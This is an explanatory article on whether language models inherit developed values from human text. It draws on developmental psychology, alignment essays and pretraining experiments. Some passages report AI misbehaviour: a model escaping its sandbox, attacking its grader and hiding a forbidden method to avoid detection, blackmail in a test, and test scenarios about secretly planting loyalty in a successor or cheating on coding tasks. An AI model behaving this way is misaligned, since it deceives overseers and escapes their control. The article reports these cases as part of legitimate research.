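# Whether language models inherit developed human values from text without a childhood

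## The argument and what childhood is thought to do

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for advice on quarrels, illnesses and money, and companies let them carry out tasks with little supervision, so it matters what values their output reflects and how reliably. People develop values such as honesty and fairness over years in which others look after them, correct them and let them feel the effects of their actions. A language model has no childhood and learns from text written mostly by adults. Some researchers and essayists think this may be enough. Their claim, called the inheritance argument, is that the text carries the values people developed by growing up, and the model picks up those values without going through that process itself.

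### How developers train a language model

Training has two phases. In the larger one, pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text, called a corpus, that includes web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. An algorithm compares that prediction with what the writer wrote and slightly adjusts the model's internal connections to make the correct piece more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

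The product is a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. It will continue a sermon if given the opening of one, and it will probably continue the abuse if given the opening of an abusive forum thread. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes an output more or less likely according to a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings, often through a reward model trained to score outputs as people would, or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs.

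Pretraining does not explicitly teach values. But Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning in this phase, along with an initial leaning towards whatever values are implicit in the corpus.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the inheritance argument runs as follows.

1. Adults' text expresses the results of their development. Someone who writes about a broken promise has usually made promises, broken a few and minded when others did.
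2. Predicting such text well requires modelling those results. To predict how an injured friend answers a half-hearted apology, a system must somehow represent what makes an apology half-hearted.
3. What a system models in this way can become its own values.
4. A language model can therefore arrive at developed values without a developmental sequence, the ordered changes from infancy to adulthood through which a person comes to hold them.

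The argument depends heavily on the word "can" in premise 3. Novelists model murderers without becoming murderers, so a defender of the argument has to explain what turns a modelled value into the system's own, and show that the training methods developers actually use do this.

The conclusion also assumes that growing up matters only for what it produces. Some results can be acquired without repeating the process that first produced them, as when a student learns calculus in a year without going through the two centuries of confusion that went into it. But nobody learns to swim just by reading, even if a good swimmer wrote the book. Much of the dispute is over whether values are more like calculus or swimming.

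### Four things "having a value" can mean

Suppose an accountant finds that she made a mistake in a client's books. She may recognise honesty, meaning she can tell a frank report from a misleading one. She may judge by it and conclude that hiding the mistake would be wrong. She may act on it and tell the client. And she may hold to it under pressure, so that she tells the client even though her boss forbids it, and would do the same ten years later among colleagues who wouldn't.

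For language models, the evidence is strongest for recognition. Researchers look for a moral representation, a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes moral categories, such as care from betrayal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate patterns for all five categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological scheme for sorting moral concerns. It found them in base models, which have had no post-training. There is also some evidence for judgment. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) elicited moral verdicts from base models without human labels, and these verdicts scored higher than those of ordinary chatbots on two standard tests.

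It is harder to show that a model acts on its values and holds to them. An action-guiding value changes what an agent does, not only what it says or recognises. A value-action gap is a measured difference between the values an agent states and the actions it chooses. A stable value persists across situations, under pressure and through further training. The signs of stability are less encouraging. Aydin and colleagues observe that users can rather easily prompt even leading models out of their safeguards, and that well-meant fine-tuning can accidentally worsen a model's conduct. *Building Morally Serious Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar division, from noticing that something matters morally to having what it calls a stable agentic centre.

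The inheritance argument may succeed for some of these senses and fail for others. For example, a corpus might supply everything recognition requires without supplying anything that would keep the accountant honest when her boss opposes it.

### What development contributes to a person

Babies are born prepared to engage with other people. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first decade of the ManyBabies consortium, which confirmed across 67 laboratories that infants prefer the high, melodic speech that adults in most cultures use with them. This preference was stronger in babies who were growing up with the variety of English on the recordings, so experience influences it early. It is much less clear whether babies are also born with a preference for good behaviour. Earlier experiments had suggested that infants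 prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders. When 37 laboratories repeated the test with a single method, the results did not support the hypothesis, and the consortium could not tell whether the hypothesis or the method was at fault. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find the preference, by measuring where infants look instead of what they reach for.

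*A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy* (Dahl and Killen, 2018) defines morality as norms about other people's welfare, rights, fairness and justice, and by that definition one-year-olds don't have it yet. Most infants begin to help around their first birthday, for instance by handing back a pen an adult has dropped, but the same infant may ignore the next pen and keep playing. Toddlers of this age also hit and kick people for no apparent reason and without visible anger. By three or four, children judge some acts to be wrong because they are concerned for the person affected. Most children think hurting someone would be wrong even if a parent or teacher allowed it, though they accept that a teacher may change the dress code.

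Adults correct children throughout the years in between. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, observed 26 infants at home at 14, 19 and 24 months. When a child hurt somebody, mothers gave more direct commands, stepped in physically more often and compromised less than when the child endangered itself or made a mess. Children also complied most readily when they had hurt somebody. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* connects caregivers' praise early in the second year with the growth of helping. Some consequences don't involve an adult, as when a playmate who gets hit cries and may not come back. Dahl and Killen hold that children construct morality out of such exchanges and sometimes reject what their parents tell them, so neither "innate" nor "learned" describes the result.

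Much of this takes place inside an attachment, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's term for the lasting bond that leads an infant to seek safety with a particular caregiver. Because of this bond, correction arguably matters to the child beyond the information it carries, since it comes from someone the child loves and depends on. Language is part of all of this too, but as something one person says to one child about what the child has just done.

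Children later move from obeying rules to endorsing them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called a child's morality heteronomous when the child sees rules as binding because adults set them, and autonomous once the child accepts rules for the sake of fair cooperation. Hammond (2014), in *Children's early helping in action*, draws attention to an earlier level in Piaget's work, a morality in action, at which toddlers interact with other people before they can reason about what they owe them.

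### Kohlberg's six stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into the best-known account of moral development. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, the most famous about a man called Heinz who could save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and scored the reasons they gave, whichever way they decided. The reasons fell into six stages:

1. Obedience: an act is wrong if it brings punishment.
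2. Exchange: an act is right if it serves one's own interests, fair trades included.
3. Good relations: one should do what family and friends expect of a good person.
4. Social order: one should keep the law and do one's duty, because society depends on it.
5. Social contract: laws bind because people could agree to them, and people may change them.
6. Universal principles: one should follow principles of justice that hold for everyone, even against the law.

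Kohlberg claimed that people move through these stages in a fixed order and skip none. If that holds for every mind that comes to have mature values, the inheritance argument is false.

The theory has drawn heavy criticism, however. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had based the stages on interviews with boys and men, and that the stages rank impartial justice above care for particular people. Cross-cultural studies found the two highest stages rare or missing in many village societies, which suggests that these stages partly describe how educated city-dwellers reason about morality. Almost nobody reached stage 6 in interviews. The theory also seems wrong about early childhood. *Why be moral?* summarises a large body of research in which young children help and share because they care about others, and fear of punishment plays little part.

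Another weakness of Kohlberg's method matters more for machines. The method scores what people say, so a system that has learned from adults' most considered prose will sound advanced however it acts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) applied the stages to language models and found that no model's distribution of stages resembled the human one. Some models argued at stages 5 and 6 while choosing actions more typical of stages 3 and 4. Assigning a stage to a choice alone does not fit well with Kohlberg's procedure, so the size of that gap should be treated with some caution. Still, one would expect such a gap if judging by a value and acting on it come from different sources.

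### The debate from Turing to model raising

The idea of giving a machine a childhood goes back at least to Turing (1950), who proposed that one might program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's. Turing hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He also saw that reward and punishment convey too little information to be the only means of teaching, so the pupil would need some "unemotional" channel such as language.

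In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the hope that an AI could acquire human values with little built-in mechanism. *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its title from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries a control lever off an alien ship and finds that it works on his own ship too. A real lever needs the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky compared loving parenting to a lever that works on human children because natural selection gave them the machinery to respond. An animal that grows a thick coat only in the cold needs more inborn complexity than one that always grows it, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sensor to its fur. By the same logic, a child who answers kindness with kindness is using an elaborate inherited response. An AI without that response would gain nothing from a kind upbringing, so a system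 that maximises paperclips would still maximise them after being raised kindly.

If upbringing works only through inborn machinery, a pretend childhood would not help a language model much. This is a problem for anyone who wants to raise an AI, but less of one for the inheritance argument. Yudkowsky, however, made the same complaint about words. He considered the word "apple" in a program's database another detached lever, because it calls up a mass of visual and bodily knowledge in a human reader and none in the program. He was criticizing databases that programmers filled in by hand. Pretraining builds internal structure that nobody wrote, which weakens the complaint but doesn't settle whether that structure is the right kind. The post also assumed that programmers would have to write resentment into an AI explicitly. That assumption has not held up, since base models can convincingly imitate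 sullen teenagers when prompted.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave low odds that AI systems would end up aligned with human values by default. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody could point to where. Neural networks often represent everyday concepts such as "tree" more simply, in a form as simple as one direction in their internal activity. Wentworth argued that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information relevant to things far away, so any predictor with limited capacity will tend to use it. Human values may also be a natural abstraction, and Wentworth put the chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of them higher, at about 70%.

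The harder part was getting a system to pursue what it represents. Feedback from people is a proxy for what they value, and a capable learner may model the proxy itself, including its mistakes. Success requires feedback that is good enough to single out human values but too noisy to reveal how developers collected it, and it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Wentworth put the chance of success here at 10 to 20%, given success with the representation. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7 to 14%, which fits the overall estimate of about 10%, with perhaps half that in the long run. Most of the doubt is therefore about premise 3, the step from modelling values to having them. Wentworth also set a very high bar, an AI that people could trust to design its successors. A decent assistant might be much more likely.

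Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), argued that for a capable enough AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm. Viteri reasoned that only a small set of minds work well, that these minds converge on similar concepts, and that values consist of concepts. In Viteri's view, even octopuses would have learned to cooperate on a vast scale and would have fairly human values by the time they had built a computer industry. Viteri conceded that the argument was missing a link, since agents that only want to make paperclips might also cooperate well.

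Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied that the post never specified what kind of AI it meant. He argued that a rock raised in a loving family would do nothing, and that a chess program able to roam the house would find a board and play itself for ten years, whatever the family did. In his view, children learn to play with others because they have a drive to play. If programmers build that drive into an AI, they are supplying part of its nature, and if they don't, the AI won't have a human childhood. Viteri agreed that programmers must build something in, but thought a small amount would be enough.

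In Byrnes's best example, a child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, whereas a system that learns only to predict will say it where other people would. The system will learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because that signal doesn't help it predict them. The same example with guilt or concern in place of hunger directly challenges premise 3. Byrnes did allow that a system trained to imitate children might behave like a child, but called this a different subject from having a childhood. Since the inheritance argument is about imitation, the reply doesn't refute it, but the argument can't rely on the analogy with upbringing.

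The opposite programme has since returned under the name "model raising". Aydin and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining yields a mixture of personas, characters a model can simulate, without committing it to any of them, and that post-training comes too late to fix this. They propose rewriting the corpus as the life of a single "I" that reads books, talks with a grandfather and moves from simple lessons to hard dilemmas. They report no experiment. This childhood would also consist entirely of text, mostly written by existing language models, so they too assume that text can convey values. They deny only that unordered text by many unrelated writers does it well. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose adding explicit rules that a program can check, because values that a model learns from stories are hard to inspect.

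### The Cosmos Institute essay

Harry Law's *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, April 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the inheritance argument. Law starts from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Law accepts the thesis as logic but finds it misleading about systems that learn from human writing. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception. Law argues that a system that learns language at scale learns those relations. Law suggests that such a system may be unable to master language while staying indifferent to its norms, because the meaning of words depends on what people do with them. In this account, pretraining leaves a "normative prior", a rough default sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable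 answer, and post-training selects within it.

Law cites a March 2026 study of strategic games in which base models predicted human choices better than their post-trained versions by nearly ten to one, though only in games of several rounds, where players can reciprocate and retaliate. Law also cites work by the AI company Anthropic, which found patterns in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and traced them largely to pretraining. When researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed more often in a test. Both findings support the view that models inherit something human from text, but neither shows that what they inherit is good.

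Law concedes that models do not inherit the best of us: "Rather they inherit all of us". Anthropic's report on its Mythos model describes it breaking out of a restricted environment, attacking a program that graded its work, and, in rare cases, reaching an answer by a forbidden method and then redoing the problem properly to avoid detection. To Law these look like the shortcuts of a desperate professional. The concession is consistent with models inheriting human values, but it considerably weakens the claim that those values are developed. Part of growing up is learning which impulses not to follow, and if a model inherits the whole human range, something other than childhood has to do that sorting.

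Law says the view would be refuted if base models showed no greater tendency towards human behaviour under some prompts than under others. It would also be refuted if post-training could align a system that had never encountered human language, demonstrations or ratings as readily as it aligns a language model. The first test is easy to pass, because pretraining teaches models to continue text to suit its context. The second is more demanding, but passing it would show only that human text makes alignment easier. Passing both would not show that a model keeps its values when acting on them puts it at a disadvantage.

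Law also considers the objection that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not therefore a saint. Law replies that a simulator of the full human range has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. On this account, that structure is raw material, and post-training and prompting determine which part of the inheritance governs conduct. Law acknowledges that hostile fine-tuning can remove the post-training layer with surprisingly little data.

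## What adult writing contains and what it leaves out

The first premise of the inheritance argument is that adults' text expresses the results of their development, and much of it plainly does. Suppose a woman asks an online forum whether she was wrong to miss her brother's wedding for a work trip. One stranger says she was, because the trip could have waited. Another blames her boss. She explains that she had only just started the job, but somebody points out that she had known the date for a year. A man adds that he skipped his sister's wedding in 2009 and they have barely spoken since. The woman then drafts an apology and promises to fly out at Christmas. The thread contains a verdict with a reason, some blame, an excuse and a rebuttal, an apology, a promise, and a story about the consequences of a similar act. A corpus contains many such threads, including some where the excuse succeeds,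 so a model has examples from which to learn the difference between excuses that succeed and excuses that fail.

Li and Tomasello (2021) argue in *On the Moral Functions of Language* that people use language to start, maintain and revise moral norms. Flatmates start a norm when they agree on a cleaning rota, maintain it when they complain about the dishes, and revise it when one persuades the others that whoever works nights should do less. People do the same in writing with statutes, reprimands and letters to the editor. Writing aimed at revising norms may be the most useful of the three to a model, because people who want to change a norm have to spell out reasons that others leave unsaid.

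LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes the stronger claim that robust value alignment is impossible without language. The argument starts from principal-agent problems in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another. A car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but a mechanic who wants to sell extra parts can do so because the owner can't tell which parts are worn. LaCroix holds that aligning an AI with people has the same structure, so the main difficulty is that one side lacks information the other has. Complex cases need a rich way of passing information, and language is uniquely rich because it combines a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of new meanings.

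If LaCroix is right, a system that learns from text at least starts in the right place. But the condition LaCroix describes is necessary, not sufficient, and the mechanic in the example already speaks good English. LaCroix also has communication in mind, where the owner can ask a question and judge the answer. During pretraining, the model learns from conversations between other people and can't ask what they meant.

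### What people seldom write down

Reporting bias is the tendency to write about things because they are unusual or interesting, which means that how often something appears in text doesn't match how often it happens. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they do mention brown ones. Similarly, a local paper reports on a treasurer who stole from the swimming club but not on the previous treasurers who were honest.

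This probably distorts a model's picture of how people behave more than its picture of what they approve of. The article about the treasurer makes it clear that stealing is wrong. It is less help with ordinary decency, such as how long one can keep a borrowed book before it becomes rude, and much of acting well consists of such judgments.

Nobody in the forum thread tells the woman that her brother's feelings matter, because everybody takes it for granted. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) observe in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that values can run so deep in a culture that its members no longer notice them. Some of these values leave traces in idioms. Australians are suspicious of "tall poppies", a Japanese saying warns that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down, and Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. A model that learns how people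 use these phrases learns something about conformity and self-assertion that few writers set out to explain.

Reactions may work in a similar way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the effect in its title, though the beliefs it worked with were distressing ones. If the effect also holds for moral beliefs, a model could pick up a value that nobody states. For example, it could learn that promises should be kept from a writer's outrage at a broken one.

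Tone and timing are harder to recover. "Sorry" looks the same in print whether the woman says it at once or after three weeks of silence, and whether she shrugs or cries. Text also leaves out most of the effort of self-control. Someone in that thread may have typed a cruel reply, thought about it for ten minutes and deleted it, and the corpus has no trace of him. Novels and diaries partly make up for this, although a novelist writes about temptation afterwards, knowing how the story ends. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which trained a model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, notes that the Brontës often depict moral struggle and the tension between desire and social constraint.

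Finally, people don't always act on the values they profess in writing. A man who writes about the importance of family loyalty may not have phoned his mother in months, but the corpus contains only what he wrote. A system trained on such text would probably represent people as better than they are. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found this pattern when it compared simulated survey respondents with data from real people. It tested models from Anthropic, among others, and companies train their models to be agreeable, so the corpus may be only part of the cause.

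### Whose values they are

The inheritance argument is about text written by adults with developed values, but a corpus also includes posts by trolls and fraudsters, fan fiction by thirteen-year-olds, villains' speeches, and long stretches of data that express no values. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both a troll's posts and those of the moderator who bans him.

Adult writers are not always mature. Someone who thinks models inherit developed values from text can reply that not every writer has to be, because text often judges bad conduct as well as recording it. For example, a moderator explains a ban, or a villain usually comes to a bad end. This is a good reply where somebody has objected. It is weaker for casual unkindness that nobody nearby minds, because the text gives a model no sign that anything is wrong.

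The writers are also an unrepresentative group of adults. According to Johnson and colleagues, over 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, was in English. In 2020 and 2021, about 98% of people in Northern Europe had internet access, compared with 29% in Africa. In 2021, before OpenAI had done much to adjust the model's behaviour, Johnson and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3 summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values. The summaries turned Australia's firearms policy into a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice. They preserved the values in United Nations documents better, perhaps because committees had already worded those documents to suit many cultures.

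This was an exploratory study of hand-picked texts and a model that no longer exists, and current models summarise far more faithfully. But in its errors, GPT-3 replaced the author's values in the text it was summarising with values more common in its training data, which suggests that a model inherits the values of the people who wrote the most training text.

### Models that have read only old books

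If text carries its authors' values, a model trained only on writing from one period should share that period's morals. Asking a modern model to imitate the period would not test this, because the model has also been trained on later text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model given examples of period prose still did not write in period style. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The study tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text.

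Several groups have since trained language models only on text from before a certain year. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned from text written before 1913. The best-known example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its internal connections, and it learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

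Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, put twelve moral questions from old opinion polls to talkie and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, which each model had to complete with a judgment and a reason. A 1936 question about married women's jobs, for example, became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband can support the household. Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", though it gave the opposite judgment in other attempts. It also predicted that interracial marriages would fail. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve questions.

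The result of ten out of twelve exaggerates the general difference, since the researchers looked for contested topics and chose some because opinion had shifted so much. GPT-5.5 is also a much larger model with extensive post-training. In 94 of 300 attempts, it commented on the question instead of taking a side, until the researchers forced it to choose. A fairer comparison would use the modern counterpart listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the makers' list of models, which has the same design and the same amount of training computation.

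The researchers also compared talkie's answers with real public opinion. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first run between 1936 and 1969, and talkie agreed with the majority on five. This is weak evidence, because each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would match the majority on four on average, and the polls were run some years after the latest book talkie was trained on. Modern readers, however, easily noticed that its morals were different. In an experiment, 121 people rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind and honest, and their rating fell from 5.5 out of 7 to 4.7 after they questioned talkie.

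Models trained on old Polish text show the same thing in an uglier form. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented the figures. The larger model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with a birth notice. There was only one sample of each kind, so the results show that a prompt can elicit the prejudice, but not how often it would appear unprompted.

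These results support the claim that text transmits values, but they cast doubt on calling those values "developed". Many writers in 1930 thought that people of different races should not marry, even though they had all been through childhood. A model that learns faithfully from their writing will learn this view too. Today's corpus must also contain views that will look as bad in a century, and nobody can filter out the mistaken ones that almost everyone still holds.

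Even for its own period, the written record covers only some of the people. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports asking talkie 70 times who it was. Its answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman". Yakura and colleagues therefore describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and warn against treating it as a sample of what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, raises the more basic doubt that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

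### What people write about AI

Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, and adults write about AIs very differently from how they write about each other. The corpus contains films about murderous computers and technical papers on how a system might deceive its makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. This is a much better test than comparing finished products from different companies.

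The researchers trained every version of the model on about 550 billion tokens. One version had ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total. Two more had ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, written by other language models, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers intended. In a typical scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it. The extra documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

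The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the researchers told the model that it was an AI.

| What the model read about AI | Base model, scenarios covered | Base model, scenarios held back | After post-training, scenarios covered | After post-training, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
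| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

In a study by Tice and colleagues, ordinary writing about AI made the base model behave worse, and adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. They note that their good documents often describe an AI that considers the wrong action and explains why it won't take it. People seldom write down that part of self-control, so the documents may have helped by supplying what the rest of the corpus lacks. Fictional stories about good AIs helped much less than these documents did.

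All four versions then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on good examples kept almost all of its advantage, choosing badly 12% of the time, against 41% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model already represents clearly. But when the bad examples came only at the very end of base-model training, the model still chose badly 48% of the time after post-training.

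*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that values present from the start of pretraining may last better than those added at the end. But in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, starting early helped only slightly, unlike in a childhood where the first years matter most. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 12% of the time when good documents were spread over the whole of training, and 14% when a tenth as many documents were added in the last stretch.

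These results should be read with caution. The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two printed options is very different from acting over hours with real tools. The good documents barely changed the models' scores on a standard personality test, so the effect may be narrow. Post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach reasoning.

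In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* filled that last gap. It describes training models the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then on mathematics, code and reasoning. On the original scenarios, the model trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two behaved mostly alike. On tasks where the models acted on their own, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, neither differed reliably from a model trained without the extra documents.

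Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked at what it takes to undo such an effect. They used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One of their models was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and never mentions price. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either following the charter or minimising cost. When the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage of training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that rate fell to 13%.

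The same experiment also compared describing a rule with showing somebody follow it. In one version, the practice examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of those clauses with general descriptions of AIs that obeyed them. If this holds for ordinary text, a model may learn more from the story of the man who skipped his sister's wedding than from many general remarks about the importance of family. But even worked cases gave only limited protection against practice examples that contradicted the charter. When Baines and colleagues asked the model that now mostly chose the cheapest crew about its principles, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

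## How predicting text produces moral concepts

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that a system can't predict adults' writing well without modelling the values behind it. During pretraining, an algorithm only scores the model's predictions of text, so anything the model learns about morality, such as what betrayal is and whether it is wrong, has to come from that scoring.

### What the score rewards

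Take a text of n pieces, x₁ to xₙ. The score, which researchers call the loss, is

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the piece the writer actually wrote, given everything before it. The loss is the average number of bits per piece. A piece adds zero bits if P is 1, one bit if P is one half, and two bits if P is one quarter. Training lowers this average, and the formula has no term for truth or decency.

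Suppose a story begins "She read his diary aloud to his rivals. He felt" and the next word is "betrayed". A model that has learned little more than which words are common might give that word a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 5.6 bits. A model that gives it a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 1.7 bits, about 3.9 bits lower.

The model can't reduce its loss this way by expecting betrayal everywhere. Probabilities add up to one, so a higher figure for "betrayed" means lower figures for "sick", "humiliated" and every other continuation. If writers choose "betrayed" 30% of the time after the diary sentence, giving it a probability of 0.30 raises the loss on each of the other 70% of continuations by about half a bit, but lowers the average loss by about 0.8 bits. In "She read his poem aloud to his friends. He felt", the same probability would be too high and would raise the average loss. To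 do better on the first sentence without doing worse on the second, the model has to respond to the difference between them, which is that a diary is private and rivals will use what they hear.

A model could handle this pair with a crude association between "diary" and "rivals". But people also betray each other by forwarding a confidential email, selling the family farm behind a brother's back or giving evidence against a friend. A model has a limited number of connections and can't store a separate rule for every case. One internal pattern that responds to all these cases, and raises the odds of anger, apologies and revenge later in the text, improves prediction more than a list of phrases. This is Wentworth's argument about natural abstractions, restated in terms of limited capacity. It makes a general concept of betrayal likely, but a large enough patchwork of associations could also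 predict text well, so researchers have to look inside the model to see which it has learned.

### A mixture of writers

The best prediction also depends on who is writing. One can express the model's prediction as a weighted mixture over possible authors and, within fiction, over characters:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₐ P(a | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | a, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the weight of author a, which is the probability that this author wrote the text so far. The second is the probability that this author would write xₜ next. By Bayes' rule, an author's weight is proportional to how common such authors are, multiplied by how likely they were to write the text so far.

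Suppose only two kinds of author could have written the diary story. A serious dramatist has a weight of 0.7 and would write "betrayed" 40% of the time, while a writer of farce has a weight of 0.3 and would write it 7% of the time. The mixture gives "betrayed" a probability of 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.07, or about 0.30. If an earlier sentence had described the whole school as helpless with laughter, the weights might shift to 0.2 and 0.8, and the probability would fall to about 0.14.

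Any predictor's output can be written in this form, so the formula doesn't imply that a model stores a list of authors. But there is evidence that models infer a good deal about who is writing. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) is guessing a blogger's gender from the blog, which base models do far better than people.

The mixture matters because both writers need the concept of betrayal but differ in their attitude to it. The farce is funny only if reading out the diary is a betrayal, and a character who reads it out from spite has to know exactly what will hurt. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for representing both betrayal and every attitude to it that writers and characters take.

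### Probes and steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They might run 100 sentences about betrayal and 100 similar sentences without it through the model, then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the first group and low for the second. If the same sum also separates new sentences, the model represents the distinction in a form that is easy to extract. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and sentences can lie at different distances along it.

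In steering, researchers add the direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is running and check whether the output changes. If it does, the output can depend on the information that a probe found in the activations.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues used both kinds of method to study seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. For each of the five categories of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines in the school play. They also assembled a set of scenarios that only breach social convention. To get a direction for loyalty, for example, they subtracted the average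 activations for the convention scenarios from the average for the loyalty scenarios. They then tested each direction on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral category.

All five directions separated the moral posts from the comparison posts in all seven base models, but only modestly. The distance between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 of the typical spread within a group, so they overlapped heavily. When one post is picked at random from each group, the direction ranks the moral one higher more than 55% of the time in all 35 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for each case come from the layer where separation was greatest, which slightly inflates them. Authority was the easiest category to separate, and loyalty, which includes betrayal, was the hardest.

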